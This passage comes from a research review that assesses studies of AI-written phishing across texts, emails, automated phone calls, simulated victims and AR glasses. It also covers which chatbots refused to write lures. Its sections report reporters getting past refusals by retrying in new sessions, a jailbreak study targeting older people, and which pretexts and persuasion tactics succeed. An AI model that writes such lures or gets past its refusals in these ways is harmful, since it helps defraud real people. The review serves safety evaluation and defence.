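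Both outlets also reported that AI matched or outperformed humans about 80% of the time. In the paper, GPT-4 did better with 12 of the 25 participants, the students did better with seven, and the two tied with six. GPT-4 therefore matched or outperformed the students with 18 participants (72%), while the students matched or outperformed GPT-4 with 13 (52%).

KSL quotes Francia as saying the research shows how sophisticated "the current state of AI" is. But GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and the researchers didn't record which version they used. A current model might do considerably better against the same students.

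### Can people tell who wrote a message?

After the ranking, Francia and colleagues told participants that AI had written one or more of the messages and asked them to mark which ones. Participants correctly classified 156 of the 300 messages, or 52% (95% confidence interval about 45% to 59%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Emojis were a useful clue, appearing in 66% of GPT-4's messages and only 2% of the students'. Someone who attributed every message with an emoji to AI, and every other message to a human, would have been right about 82% of the time. Five participants mentioned emojis when explaining their choices, but three of them took emojis as a sign of a human writer. Those who mentioned personal details generally attributed personal messages to humans and impersonal ones to AI, which was little help because GPT-4 had tailored its messages too. Nearly half of the participants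 said they were unsure or going by instinct.

A simple classifier did much better than the participants. It was right about 89% of the time, even after the researchers had removed the emojis, standardised the links and cut the messages to equal lengths. They trained it on messages to 20 of the targets and tested it on messages to the other five, repeating this until it had classified all 300. It learned to separate one model's messages from those of one group of students, so it might fail on a newer model or a different group of writers.

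Whether a human or an AI wrote a message is a poor guide to whether it is safe to click, because humans also write fraudulent messages and many honest businesses use AI to write theirs. Francia and colleagues recommend checking whether the sender, channel, request and link fit what the recipient would expect.

### An automated caller

People find it easier to recognise a machine on the phone, but many still gave it information. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, connected GPT-4-Turbo to speech software so it could hold a phone conversation without human help. The study appeared at the AsiaCCS security conference in 2025 under a different title.

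The researchers recruited 240 people online to play the secretary of an invented company. Each participant had a file of public and sensitive information about the company, all of it fictitious, and answered three automated calls. Two of the calls had harmless aims. The other, placed at random among the three, was an attempt to get the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's username and password, or the secretary's social security number. Participants did not know that the callers were automated or what the calls were for.

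The researchers divided the participants into four groups and gave each a stronger warning than the last. The figures below for the two middle groups are calculated from the paper's breakdown of failed calls.

| Instructions | Disclosed sensitive information | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be professional | 46 of 60 | 77% |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% |
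| The same, with examples such as passwords and direct phone numbers | 23 of 60 | 38% |
| Be careful, because phone fraudsters have already attacked the company | 20 of 60 | 33% |
| All groups | 124 of 240 | 52% |

About half of all participants disclosed something sensitive, as did a third of the group given the strongest warning. That group had only 60 people, so the 95% confidence interval for its disclosure rate runs from about 23% to 46%. Clear instructions helped a great deal, but the last two groups differed by only three people, so the study can't show whether news of earlier attacks added anything.

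These rates are probably higher than a real caller would get. As in other role-plays, participants had nothing to lose, and their assigned job was to be helpful on the phone. The researchers say the results don't transfer directly to the real world. They also excluded 20 people who let a call go to an answering machine. Those would count as failures in a real campaign, so the 52% is best compared with a click rate among people who opened an email.

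The study also had no human callers, so it doesn't show whether a person reading from a script would have obtained more information or less. It does show that a model from 2023 could hold a phone conversation well enough to obtain information from cooperative people.

After the calls, the researchers told participants that the callers were automated and asked when they had suspected it. About 82% said they had recognised an AI immediately or after a few exchanges. Some of this may be hindsight, since only 30% had said before being told that anything was unusual about the caller's voice or manner of speaking. If the answers are accurate, though, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed something did so to a caller they had quickly recognised as a machine. Companies use automated callers for ordinary business, so participants had no reason to treat a synthetic voice as proof of fraud. A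 more realistic voice might still help an attacker somewhat. Participants who found the voice more realistic were more likely to disclose something, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

A fraudulent call cost 39 cents on average. Dividing by the success rates gives a cost per disclosure of 50 cents in the group with no warning and $1.16 in the group with the strongest warning. Czybik and colleagues' tailored emails cost about 30 cents per click. The calls look cheap by comparison, since a password is worth more than a click, but the comparison is biased in their favor because the emails went to real inboxes.

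### What does a conversation add?

An email has to make its whole case at once, but in a conversation an attacker can start with something harmless, find out what the target cares about, answer objections and wait for a good moment to make the request. Figueiredo and colleagues saw some of this in their calls, where the model made up a full name, an email address and a phone number on the spot when participants asked for proof of identity.

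But the model can also make mistakes when it answers. One participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name and hung up when the model invented one. In another call, the model introduced itself by the participant's name. It also tended to interrupt people who were spelling something out, which made it worse at obtaining passwords.

A conversation also lets the target stall without being rude. Of the 116 participants who didn't disclose anything sensitive, 48 never refused. They offered to transfer the call to a colleague, for example, or asked the caller to send an email. In a real company, stalling could be an effective defence because it passes the request to someone with more time to check it, but it could also give the attacker a second attempt. The experiment ended before either could happen.

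Longer calls were less likely to succeed. Successful calls lasted 92 seconds on average, and the paper's figures imply about 127 seconds for failed ones. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that longer calls give people more opportunities to notice the fraud. That may be true, but success also shortened calls, because the caller was supposed to hang up once it had the information. This alone would probably produce the same pattern.

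To measure what conversation adds, researchers would have to try the same pretext on two comparable groups, with a single message for one and a conversation for the other. None of the experiments described here did this. The gap between the caller's 52% and the click rates of a few per cent in many email tests is very weak evidence about the benefit of conversation, because the role-play, the request and the measure of success were all different.

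### Simulated victims

Experiments with human targets are slow and raise ethical problems, so several research groups have used language models to play both attacker and victim. *From Trust to Compromise* (Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for phishing that unfolds over many messages. According to the paper, earlier simulators looked only at requests for personal information within the chat. In this one, an attack succeeds only if the simulated victim completes a step outside the chat, such as entering a password on a malicious site.

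This is the same sensible improvement as measuring submitted passwords instead of clicks. The main uncertainty is still whether a model behaves like a person who could lose money or get into trouble at work. A simulated password submission is a prediction about human behaviour, and only a test on people can show whether it is accurate.

The results of *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) may not hold for real targets. In its conversations, the attacker can adapt to the victim's replies, but the victim can't get bored and leave before the fixed limit of ten exchanges, as a real target could. An attacker who needs ten exchanges has to hold a real target's attention through all of them.

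Simulated victims may also be too agreeable. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) includes a sample conversation in which Grok 4 plays an investment fraudster and Llama 3.1 405B plays the victim. The victim agrees to a test deposit within seven turns, and its published replies do little but thank the fraudster for explanations and reassurance. One sample can't show how the victims generally behaved. But developers train chatbots to be polite and cooperative, so a model is likely to be an easier target than a wary person unless researchers check its behaviour against real people's.

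In *VishBox v2*, Park, Choi and colleagues had police experts help evaluate simulated phone frauds, which ran to 571 rounds of dialogue. The evaluation supported the realism of the simulated fraudsters' procedure. This is useful because researchers can rarely obtain transcripts of real fraudulent calls. But an officer recognising the steps of a fraud does not show that the person called would believe it.

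Simulations are better suited to developing defences. Tewari and colleagues used their conversations to build a system that estimates the risk of a chat while it is still going on. It detected phishing conversations better than an existing real-time method, although the researchers describe such defences as brittle. Such a detector needs many examples of how an attack develops, and it can learn something from simulated ones even if the victims in them give in too easily.

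Very little of the research on longer written exchanges involves people. One exception is a short paper by Veisi and colleagues, presented at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction in 2025, which studies users' narratives about dealing with deceptive chatbots. Chen and colleagues classify it as research on users' susceptibility to conversational phishing. Narratives can help explain why someone trusts or doubts a chatbot, but they are not a good way to estimate how many people it would deceive.

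### Conversations guided by a camera

In some experiments, a human attacker does the talking and a model suggests what to say. Bi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering*, used augmented-reality glasses with a camera, a microphone and a text display. Their system, SEAR, matched the person in front of the glasses to a profile based on public social media. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, then suggested lines intended to win the person's trust.

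Sixty participants each had three conversations in settings made to resemble places such as coffee shops. One conversation had no technical help, one used the glasses and a model without the part that plans the conversation, and one used the full system. About 77% rated the conversation with the full system "very good", compared with 47% for the version without the planning part.

Bi and colleagues' main result is that 93.3% of participants were "susceptible to email phishing", meaning they said they would probably or definitely open a photo link from the person they had just talked to. Most people would open a photo from a pleasant new acquaintance, and usually they would be right to. Bi and colleagues report this figure only for the full system, so we can't tell how many participants would have said the same after an unaided chat.

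The evidence that SEAR increased trust is also weaker than it looks. Before the conversation, 26.7% of participants gave the highest trust rating, and afterwards 76.7% gave one of the two highest. Unless nobody gave the second-highest rating beforehand, the share giving one of the two highest ratings rose by less than the difference between these figures. Participants also took turns as attacker and target, so they would have known a good deal about the system and its purpose, and their ratings may partly reflect how impressive they found the technology.

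The researchers had collected the participants' public profiles in advance, so the system only had to find the right person in a prepared database. An attacker might not have such a database, and the experiment doesn't show that the system could have identified someone who wasn't in it.

Some of the same researchers tested a successor in *PhySE* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The new system combined a version of LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small vision-language model, with a second component that chose persuasion tactics according to how the target was responding. The researchers report that across 360 conversations with 60 participants, its average rating was 4.83 out of 5, compared with 4.73 for SEAR and 3.03 for unaided conversation. Fifty people gave the new system the top rating and 46 gave it to SEAR, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

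The comparison may not be between conversations from the same period. The participants in the two papers have the same age range, average age and numbers of men and women, and exactly the same share gave SEAR the top rating. Yu and colleagues may have reused the earlier participants' ratings, in which case people's familiarity with the glasses could have affected the result.

When the researchers removed either of the new system's two main components, its average rating fell to about 3, the same as for a conversation with no technology. Yu and colleagues conclude that both components are essential, but that doesn't explain why the simplest combination of glasses and a model, which had neither component, scored higher, at 4.13. Perhaps the incomplete versions worked badly, or perhaps participants marked them down because they could tell that something was missing.

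The new system produced a profile in 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 43.3 seconds for SEAR, so an attacker would have something personal to say much earlier. But it was slower to suggest each line, taking 5.8 seconds compared with 2.8. On the phone, participants complained about the delay even though GPT-4-Turbo usually replied within about two seconds, but a person wearing the glasses can fill the silence with small talk.

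## Which cover stories have been tested, and which persuade people?

The password-expiry notice is one of the most familiar pretexts in phishing, but in the large field tests only people wrote these notices. Weinz and colleagues and Czybik and colleagues compared them with a model's generic email, which was a staff survey, so neither test shows how well a password notice written by a model would do.

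*Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026) covers many more pretexts. The researchers used ChatGPT 5.2 to draft emails for an invented company on 17 workplace themes, including account security, vendor billing, deliveries, donations and prize surveys. After a short training module, participants classified the emails as phishing or legitimate.

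The table shows the strongest kind of test that model-written lures have had. "Rated" means people ranked or sorted the lure, scored its appearance, or said whether they would click. "Behaviour" means researchers recorded what people did. A dash means none of the studies reported a lure of that kind.

| Pretext | Email | Text message | Voice call | Fake login page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
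| Account or password problem | Rated | – | Behaviour (role-play) | Rated |
| Bank or payment | Rated | – | – | Rated |
| Job offer | Behaviour | – | – | – |
| Workplace notice or request | Behaviour | Rated | – | – |
| Academic invitation | Behaviour | – | – | – |
| Survey | Behaviour | – | – | – |
| Free gift | Behaviour | – | – | – |
| Delivery | Rated | – | – | – |
| Charity or staff benefits | Rated | – | – | – |
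| Hobby or social media post | Rated | Rated | – | – |

The voice entry covers Figueiredo and colleagues' calls in which the caller asked for a username and password, whatever the cover story. The login pages imitated four well-known brands, two of them financial.

Every email pretext in the table has moved past the "generated only" stage, but most of the other cells are empty. *GuardPhish* (2026) lists about 42 phishing scenarios across web, email, text message and voice, drawn from crime reports and earlier research. It uses them to test whether models refuse, so it doesn't show which scenarios persuade people.

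### Recreating 2,109 real phishing emails

For the email half of *From Chatbots to PhishBots?*, Saha Roy and colleagues took 2,109 real phishing emails from APWG's database, including banking scams, attempts to steal account details and fake job offers. GPT-4 turned each email into a prompt for recreating it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Bard then wrote emails from these prompts, and the researchers scored the results automatically.

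The emails' BLEU scores were 0.54 for GPT-4, 0.51 for Claude, 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.46 for Bard. Bard came much closer to the others on emails than on web pages, perhaps because an ordinary email is easier to write than a working page.

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how closely a translation matches one by a human. The standard version takes the share of words in the new text that also appear in the reference text (p₁), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃ and p₄). It combines them like this:

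BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B penalizes short texts. It equals 1 if the new text is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the new text. Identical texts score 1.

If the reference is "Your library card has expired", then "Your library card has lapsed" scores 0.67 because it shares four of its five words, three of its four pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two four-word runs with the reference. "Your library card is no longer valid" scores 0 because it shares no four-word run with the reference, although it would be an equally good pretext.

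An email can also score higher by matching bad writing in the original. The example Saha Roy and colleagues print is a notice about an expired Netflix account that spells "free" with hyphens between the letters and puts a username after the greeting. A model that fixed both would produce a more believable email and get a lower score. The request in this example also includes the original subject line and the customer's name, so some of the match comes from words the model was given.

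The paper is inconsistent about which model wrote the requests. In one place it says GPT-4 wrote them, which could have given GPT-4 an advantage, but elsewhere it says the models used their own. It also doesn't give separate scores for each cover story, so we can't tell whether the models were better at bank scams than at job offers.

### Authority, scarcity and other ways to persuade

The same cover story can pressure people in different ways. A delivery notice might set a deadline or appear to come from a customs officer. Researchers often classify these tactics using six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: authority (an official or boss is asking), scarcity (time or supply is running out), liking (the sender is friendly or similar to the reader), reciprocity (the sender has done the reader a favour), social proof (other people are doing it) and consistency (the reader has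 already committed to something).

Chen and colleagues looked for these six principles in public collections of model-written emails and call scripts. Simulated multi-turn calls scored highest on all six, single-turn scripts scored lowest, and emails fell in between. The average score for social proof rose from 0.19 in single-turn scripts to 0.83 in multi-turn calls, while reciprocity rose from 0.25 to 0.85 and liking from 0.41 to 1.00.

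Length probably explains part of this, because a longer call has room for more tactics. In the long calls, reciprocity scored only 0.24 in the first turn, about the same as in the single-turn scripts, and reached 0.61 by the sixth. But liking was already at 0.85 or above in the early turns, so length can't explain everything. The collections also came from different sources and generation procedures, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that the channel caused the differences.

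The scores came from a classifier that other researchers developed for good-faith requests, so it may misjudge fraudulent ones. The classifier also rated harmless emails as more persuasive when models wrote them. In human-written text, phishing scored higher than legitimate messages on every pair of principles that Chen and colleagues report. In model-written text, it scored higher on only 2 of the 21 pairs and lower on 12. Persuasive language is therefore a much weaker sign of fraud when models write both kinds of message.

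None of these scores measures the effect on readers. For evidence of that effect, Chen and colleagues cite *AI and Prompt Engineering*, a paper from the 2024 ECAI conference on electronics, computers and artificial intelligence. According to their summary, readers more easily recognised messages based on scarcity, and adding authority significantly reduced readers' accuracy. The summary doesn't give the number of readers or the size of either effect.

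Earlier reviews also found that scarcity makes readers suspicious, but they found the same for authority. *SoK: Human-Centered Phishing Susceptibility* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2022) reports that readers were more likely to classify an email as phishing when it used authority and scarcity. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) reports that both arouse more suspicion than appeals to liking do.

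The disagreement may come from differences in how believable the authority is. A request from the reader's own supervisor is routine, while an order from an unknown official looks suspicious. In Bethany and colleagues' test with matching briefs, the supervisor's email drew the most clicks regardless of who wrote it, although sending it from a genuine internal address helped.

Age may matter too. Zhuo and colleagues describe research in which younger people were more susceptible to scarcity, and older people to reciprocity and liking. A ranking of the six principles based on students might therefore not hold for older people.

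The categories also overlap. *A Persuasion-Based Prompt Learning Approach to Improve Smishing Detection through Data Augmentation* (Shim, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses a list that gives an email from a supposed system administrator as an example of social proof, because it mentions that colleagues are testing the same link. Another researcher could reasonably call this authority. The list also puts scarcity under "distraction", along with gains, losses and emotional states, so results for "scarcity" in one study may not match those in another.

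### Is it the story or the writer?

Bethany and colleagues gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same three briefs. The cover story mattered far more than the writer, though the apparent sender changed with the story. In the text-message study by Francia and colleagues, the topic also made a clearer difference than the writer.

Companies that run simulated phishing have compared cover stories, but not the writers of the emails. ITPro's *Kaspersky finds most effective phishing emails imitate corporate messages, delivery notifications* reports that 18.5% of recipients clicked on a notice about a failed delivery, while employees recognised most emails that made threats or promised money. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* ranks imitations of internal messages, such as HR and IT notices, first, with a failure rate of 7.4%. Fadilpašić's *Watch out — these are the phishing scams experts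 say are most likely*, from October 2026, lists announcements of new technology, gifts and insurance claims as the most effective.

These rankings don't necessarily conflict, because each company can rank only the lures it has sent, and the companies send them to different people. The rankings suggest that a field test of a model-written delivery notice, which is still missing, would be worth running.

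In some tests, the model chooses the cover story. IBM had ChatGPT identify what worries employees in a particular industry and decide who the email should appear to come from, so the test measured ChatGPT's choice of cover story as well as its writing.

The information a writer has is a separate influence. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* compared its model-written emails with real ones from APWG's database. Its emails scored 75% to 92% on personalisation, while the real spear-phishing emails scored 8.6%. The researchers attribute this advantage mainly to the social media posts the models had been given, rather than to fluent writing alone. Criminals may have used AI to write some of the real emails from 2023 onwards, so the comparison is not strictly between models and people.

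Synthetic collections can hold some of these things constant. Winokur and colleagues created pairs of emails, one legitimate and one phishing, with the same scenario and a similar tone. They varied cues such as links, attachments and urgent language, and gave some legitimate emails suspicious features so that no single cue would reveal which emails were phishing. ChatGPT 5.2 drafted all the new emails and the researchers revised them, so the collection is suitable for comparing pretexts but not models.

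A pretext works partly because it fits the reader's own job, and an invented employer removes that fit. NIST's Phish Scale, which rates how hard a phishing email is to spot, takes fit into account, but Winokur and colleagues didn't record it. This fit could matter a great deal, as it may have for Weinz and colleagues' blocked-account email at the financial company.

In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Bisztray and Gruschka (2025) used a model to turn 3,300 real emails into 19,800 variants labelled by the attacker's motive. Researchers could compare the six or so versions of each email to study the effect of wording while the story stays roughly the same, but so far the collection has been used to test models as detectors. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is closer to real behaviour. It covers over 13,000 simulated phishing attempts at 20 organisations, with emotional and contextual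 cues marked in the templates.

### Which workplaces and languages are missing?

Many of the field tests took place at universities. The main click rates from other workplaces come from the healthcare company in IBM's test and the three companies that Weinz and colleagues studied. Across these four companies, the model-written emails used only two pretexts, career advancement and a staff survey. None of these tests covered a school, a shop or a government office. Chen and colleagues' ECAI paper used police departments as a setting, but it reports only how well readers recognised the messages.

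Results from a university may not apply elsewhere. In Hoxhunt's simulations, financial services performed best and healthcare did poorly. Employees in communications also did considerably worse than those in finance.

Outside English, the behavioural evidence comes mainly from German-speaking workplaces. GPT-3.5's survey invitation did well in German at the financial company, so the language was evidently not a serious obstacle. The lack of tests in other languages matters because an attacker who can't write the target's language has the most to gain from a model. Chen and colleagues' survey includes *X-Phishing-Writer* (2024), a system for generating phishing across languages, but the system used GPT-2, a model from 2019.

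Other multilingual studies test detectors instead of people. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) used 179 emails in each of Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English and an average of 24.1% in the other three languages. Only nine of the 179 emails were phishing, and the published figures imply that Claude caught eight of them in English and all nine in Bangla. Translation seems to have increased false alarms without causing Claude to miss more phishing, although nine emails are too few to be sure. The cross-language test in *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?* (2025) paired a Chinese question with an English email, so it doesn't cover phishing written in Chinese.

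### Payment requests without a link

In business email compromise, a fraudster might pose as a supplier and ask an accounts clerk to send payments to a new bank account. This doesn't require a link or a fake page, so click rates can't measure it. Only one of the 56 studies in Chen and colleagues' survey lists this fraud as its subject, and that study examines emails found in circulation. Winokur and colleagues include vendor billing among their themes, but they measure whether emails are sorted correctly, not whether someone would pay the invoice.

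Criminals also send "callback" emails, which ask the recipient to phone a number. Hoxhunt classified 27% of these emails as invoice-themed and cites a count by the security company VIPRE in which such campaigns rose 500% in 2025. Researchers could test these lures safely by counting replies, calls to a harmless number, or attempts to start a payment that the employer has arranged to block.

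## How do models differ in ability and in willingness?

A model can do badly in a phishing test because it writes poor lures or because it refuses to write them. Suppose one model answers 20% of requests and 90% of its lures are usable, while another answers every request but only 30% of its lures are usable. From 100 requests, the first produces 18 usable lures and the second 30, so the second looks more dangerous even though the first is much better at writing lures.

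Refusals also complicate tests of other abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined some of evaluators' test questions. The evaluators could count each refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model that would answer it. Some tried to measure what the model was capable of, and others what a customer would get.

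### Emails built from Instagram posts

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh compared three commercial and two open-weight models on the same task. All five models are now at least two years old. The researchers collected 3,268 posts from 200 public Instagram accounts, chosen at random from a pool of 10,000. The models then wrote emails that each combined one of seven tactics, such as impersonation, with one of five kinds of personal context, such as the account holder's interests.

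Three language models judged each of the 17,916 emails, giving a yes or no on eight qualities, and the majority decided each one. No model judged its own emails. The researchers didn't send any of the emails. The table shows three of the qualities.

| Model | Type | Emails written | Persuasive | Personalised | Credible sender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Commercial | 2,634 | 99.7% | 92.4% | 87.7% |
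| Claude 3 Haiku | Commercial | 3,959 | 98.6% | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Commercial | 1,423 | 97.5% | 89.6% | 79.9% |
| Gemma 7B | Open-weight | 5,045 | 96.3% | 85.2% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | Open-weight | 4,855 | 78.5% | 75.3% | 57.3% |

The commercial models were more persuasive on average, but mainly because Llama did poorly. Gemma, a small model, came within about a point of Gemini. The commercial models differed more clearly from the others in how credible the sender seemed. Llama often signed its emails with a made-up nickname based on a hobby. The researchers report that when it invented a sender with a proper job title and organisation, its emails got full marks on all eight qualities. Llama's weakness was therefore inconsistency, which would matter less to an attacker who read the emails before sending them.

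The models wrote different numbers of emails, which complicates the ranking. The researchers told them to write nothing if the posts contained too little information. Each model could have written 7,000 emails if it tried all 35 combinations for all 200 people. Gemini wrote about 20% of that number, GPT-4 38% and the open-weight models around 70% each. The commercial models may have scored well partly because they skipped the harder cases. Gemma and Llama each wrote more emails with a credible sender (about 3,000 and 2,800) than GPT-4 did (about 2,300).

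Some of the missing emails may also have been refusals. GPT-4 later wrote emails for 82% of 1,750 variations of the researchers' requests, and they attribute the rest to content moderation. The scores therefore describe only the emails that each model was both able and willing to write.

The judges also differed between models. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini usually judged the emails, but Llama replaced whichever of them had written the email being judged. Llama therefore helped to judge all the commercial models' emails but none of the open-weight models'. If Llama gave higher scores than the other judges, it would have raised the commercial models' scores.

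Two people checked the judges' work on 150 emails and agreed with 97.75% of their decisions. The 27 errors mostly concerned whether the sender was credible, so on that question the judges were probably wrong about at least 9% of the emails. But they erred about equally in both directions, so errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 18 to 30 percentage points.

The researchers also recruited 70 people online. Half rated emails written by the models, and the other half rated real spear-phishing emails from APWG's database. Both groups also rated harmless emails from Enron, an energy company whose staff emails became public after its collapse. On a five-point scale of suspiciousness, the models' emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The harmless emails averaged 3.11 in the first group and 2.83 in the second, so people found the models' emails no more suspicious than the harmless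 ones.

This result probably overstates the models' ability. The researchers had removed the links, which are often the best clue, and the raters were not the people the emails were written for. Most of the names and other specifics in the emails were invented, with only one or two taken from the target's posts, and the target could often spot errors that a stranger can't. The researchers also included only seven emails from each model and did not compare the models with one another, so the ranking in the table depends on the automated judges.

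### Meta's simulated victims

Meta tried to measure ability separately from willingness when it released its Llama 3 models. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) used versions of Llama 3 without the safety training that teaches a model to refuse, and compared them with the ordinary versions of GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral 8x22B.

A language model invented a victim with a job, interests and a cultural background. The model under test then messaged a simulation of that person and tried to get them to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. Each model had 250 of these conversations, which another language model scored. Four people also rated ten conversations per model without knowing which model had produced them.

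On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), the human raters gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, the largest Llama 3 model 2.62 and Mixtral 1.53. The automated judge rated GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen significantly more successful than the largest Llama. Qwen is open-weight, so in 2024 anyone could already download a model that performed close to the best commercial model in this test.

Only the Llama models had their safety training removed, so the comparison was uneven. If safety training sometimes weakened the other models' output, their scores understate their ability. GPT-4 Turbo still ranked first, which suggests that removing a model's refusals doesn't make it better at deception than a more capable model that still has them.

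*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the same models, reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama succeeded in 24% of its phishing attempts and the 405-billion-parameter one in 14%, although the larger model is generally more capable. The smaller model also played the victim and judged the outcome, so the test may have favoured messages written in its own style.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the Llama models are unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already available to the public. That may well be right, but the claim is relative and would be just as true if all the models were dangerous.

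### Which chatbots agreed to write phishing emails?

Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (reprinted by Carrier Management, 15 September 2025) tested whether ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek would write phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused requests that made the intention to defraud clear, but all six eventually wrote deceptive emails.

Some models were more reluctant than others to write phishing messages. ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek wrote fake messages from the US tax authority and large banks, but Claude and Gemini did not. In another test, ChatGPT and Meta AI refused a request and then fulfilled it minutes later in a new session, while Claude and Gemini refused it every time. Grok also fulfilled a request in one session and refused it in another, and Gemini helped one reporter but turned down a similar request from another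 on the same day.

Because of this inconsistency, a single refusal is weak evidence about a model. A high refusal rate also offers less protection than it seems to. If a model independently refuses each attempt 90% of the time, the chance that it answers at least one of ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) ran a more systematic test alongside the Reuters investigation. They sent the same 40 requests, in four groups of ten, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to comply. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one group.

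That figure comes from each model's worst group, so it overstates how often the models complied overall. It is also imprecise, because 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the answers as compliant or not, and the paper reports no human check of these classifications. Some requests didn't mention fraud, and Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably expect a model to answer at least some of those, because it has little to distinguish them from ordinary writing tasks.

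GPT-5 was among the strictest models in Heiding and Lermen's test, but Reuters had little trouble getting phishing emails from it. The results probably differ because Heiding and Lermen scored one answer to each request, while the reporters could continue the conversation after a refusal. The reporters also used the public chatbot, which may behave differently from the version that Heiding and Lermen tested through OpenAI's programming interface.

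### Twelve clicks from 108 older volunteers

Heiding and the reporters then tested some of the emails on 108 volunteers, recruited through a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails. The reporters chose the nine emails that seemed most convincing from several dozen, and each volunteer received one to three of them.

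Twelve people clicked, or 11% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 18%). Heiding and Lermen describe them as "compromised", but clicking led straight to a page explaining the study, so they had no chance to give away information.

| Chatbot | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% | 5–16% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% | 1–10% |
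| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% | 1–22% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0–9% |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 | 0% | 0–10% |

(The emails in the table add up to 269, although the paper gives the total as 268.)

Reuters warns against concluding that Meta AI is the most persuasive chatbot and ChatGPT the least, because the study was not designed to compare them. The intervals around their click rates overlap, and ChatGPT's true rate could be higher than the rate observed for Meta AI. The study used only nine emails from five chatbots, so the results also depend heavily on the cover stories. One of Meta AI's successful emails offered a discount programme for seniors, while one of Grok's invited people to learn about a charity.

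Reuters also mentions that clients of the security company Proofpoint sent simulated phishing emails to their employees in 2024, and 5.8% of the emails succeeded. The volunteers clicked on about 4.5% of the emails they received, which is slightly lower. The 11% figure isn't comparable with Proofpoint's because it is per person, not per email. The study had no younger participants and no emails written by people, so it can't show whether older people are more vulnerable or whether the chatbots write better lures than criminals do.

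### What have developers published about their newest models?

Reuters notes that OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described the model as useful for drafting phishing emails and said that OpenAI had trained it to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests.

Developers now usually publish a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major model. Recent cards contain much about refusals but little about phishing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave harmless responses to 94.7% of these requests without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, and to 99.5% with them. No heading in the card's table of contents mentions phishing or fraud.

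An overall rate like this can't be used as a phishing result. Without the app's instructions, Fable 5.1 scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5 (96.3%), but most of that gap came from questions about illegal drugs. The lower score is therefore not evidence that Fable 5.1, the newer model, was more willing to help with phishing.

Anthropic also tested how well a version of the model without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, which is closer to a test of persuasive ability. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated, as they were in Meta's test two years earlier.

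OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked to carry out tasks that would help someone commit fraud. Fraud covers much more than phishing, though, and a model can improve on its predecessor and still comply often. OpenAI also built these tests around requests that earlier models had handled badly, so even a precise score would not show how often Astra helps in ordinary use.

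OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity requests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model could refuse to help with hacking and still write a convincing email about an unpaid invoice, so these figures don't show how willing either model is to write phishing content.

No published test appears to measure how well Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4, the latest Grok or the leading open-weight models of late 2026 write phishing messages. Research on the subject has used older models. In Chen and colleagues' table of methods for generating phishing, most of the models named are versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the newest is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. Scores for those models can't show how persuasive the current ones are or how often they refuse.

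### Are unrestricted models the main danger?

Models that refuse nothing have two advantages for a criminal. They answer every request, and someone who runs one privately has no account for a company to close.

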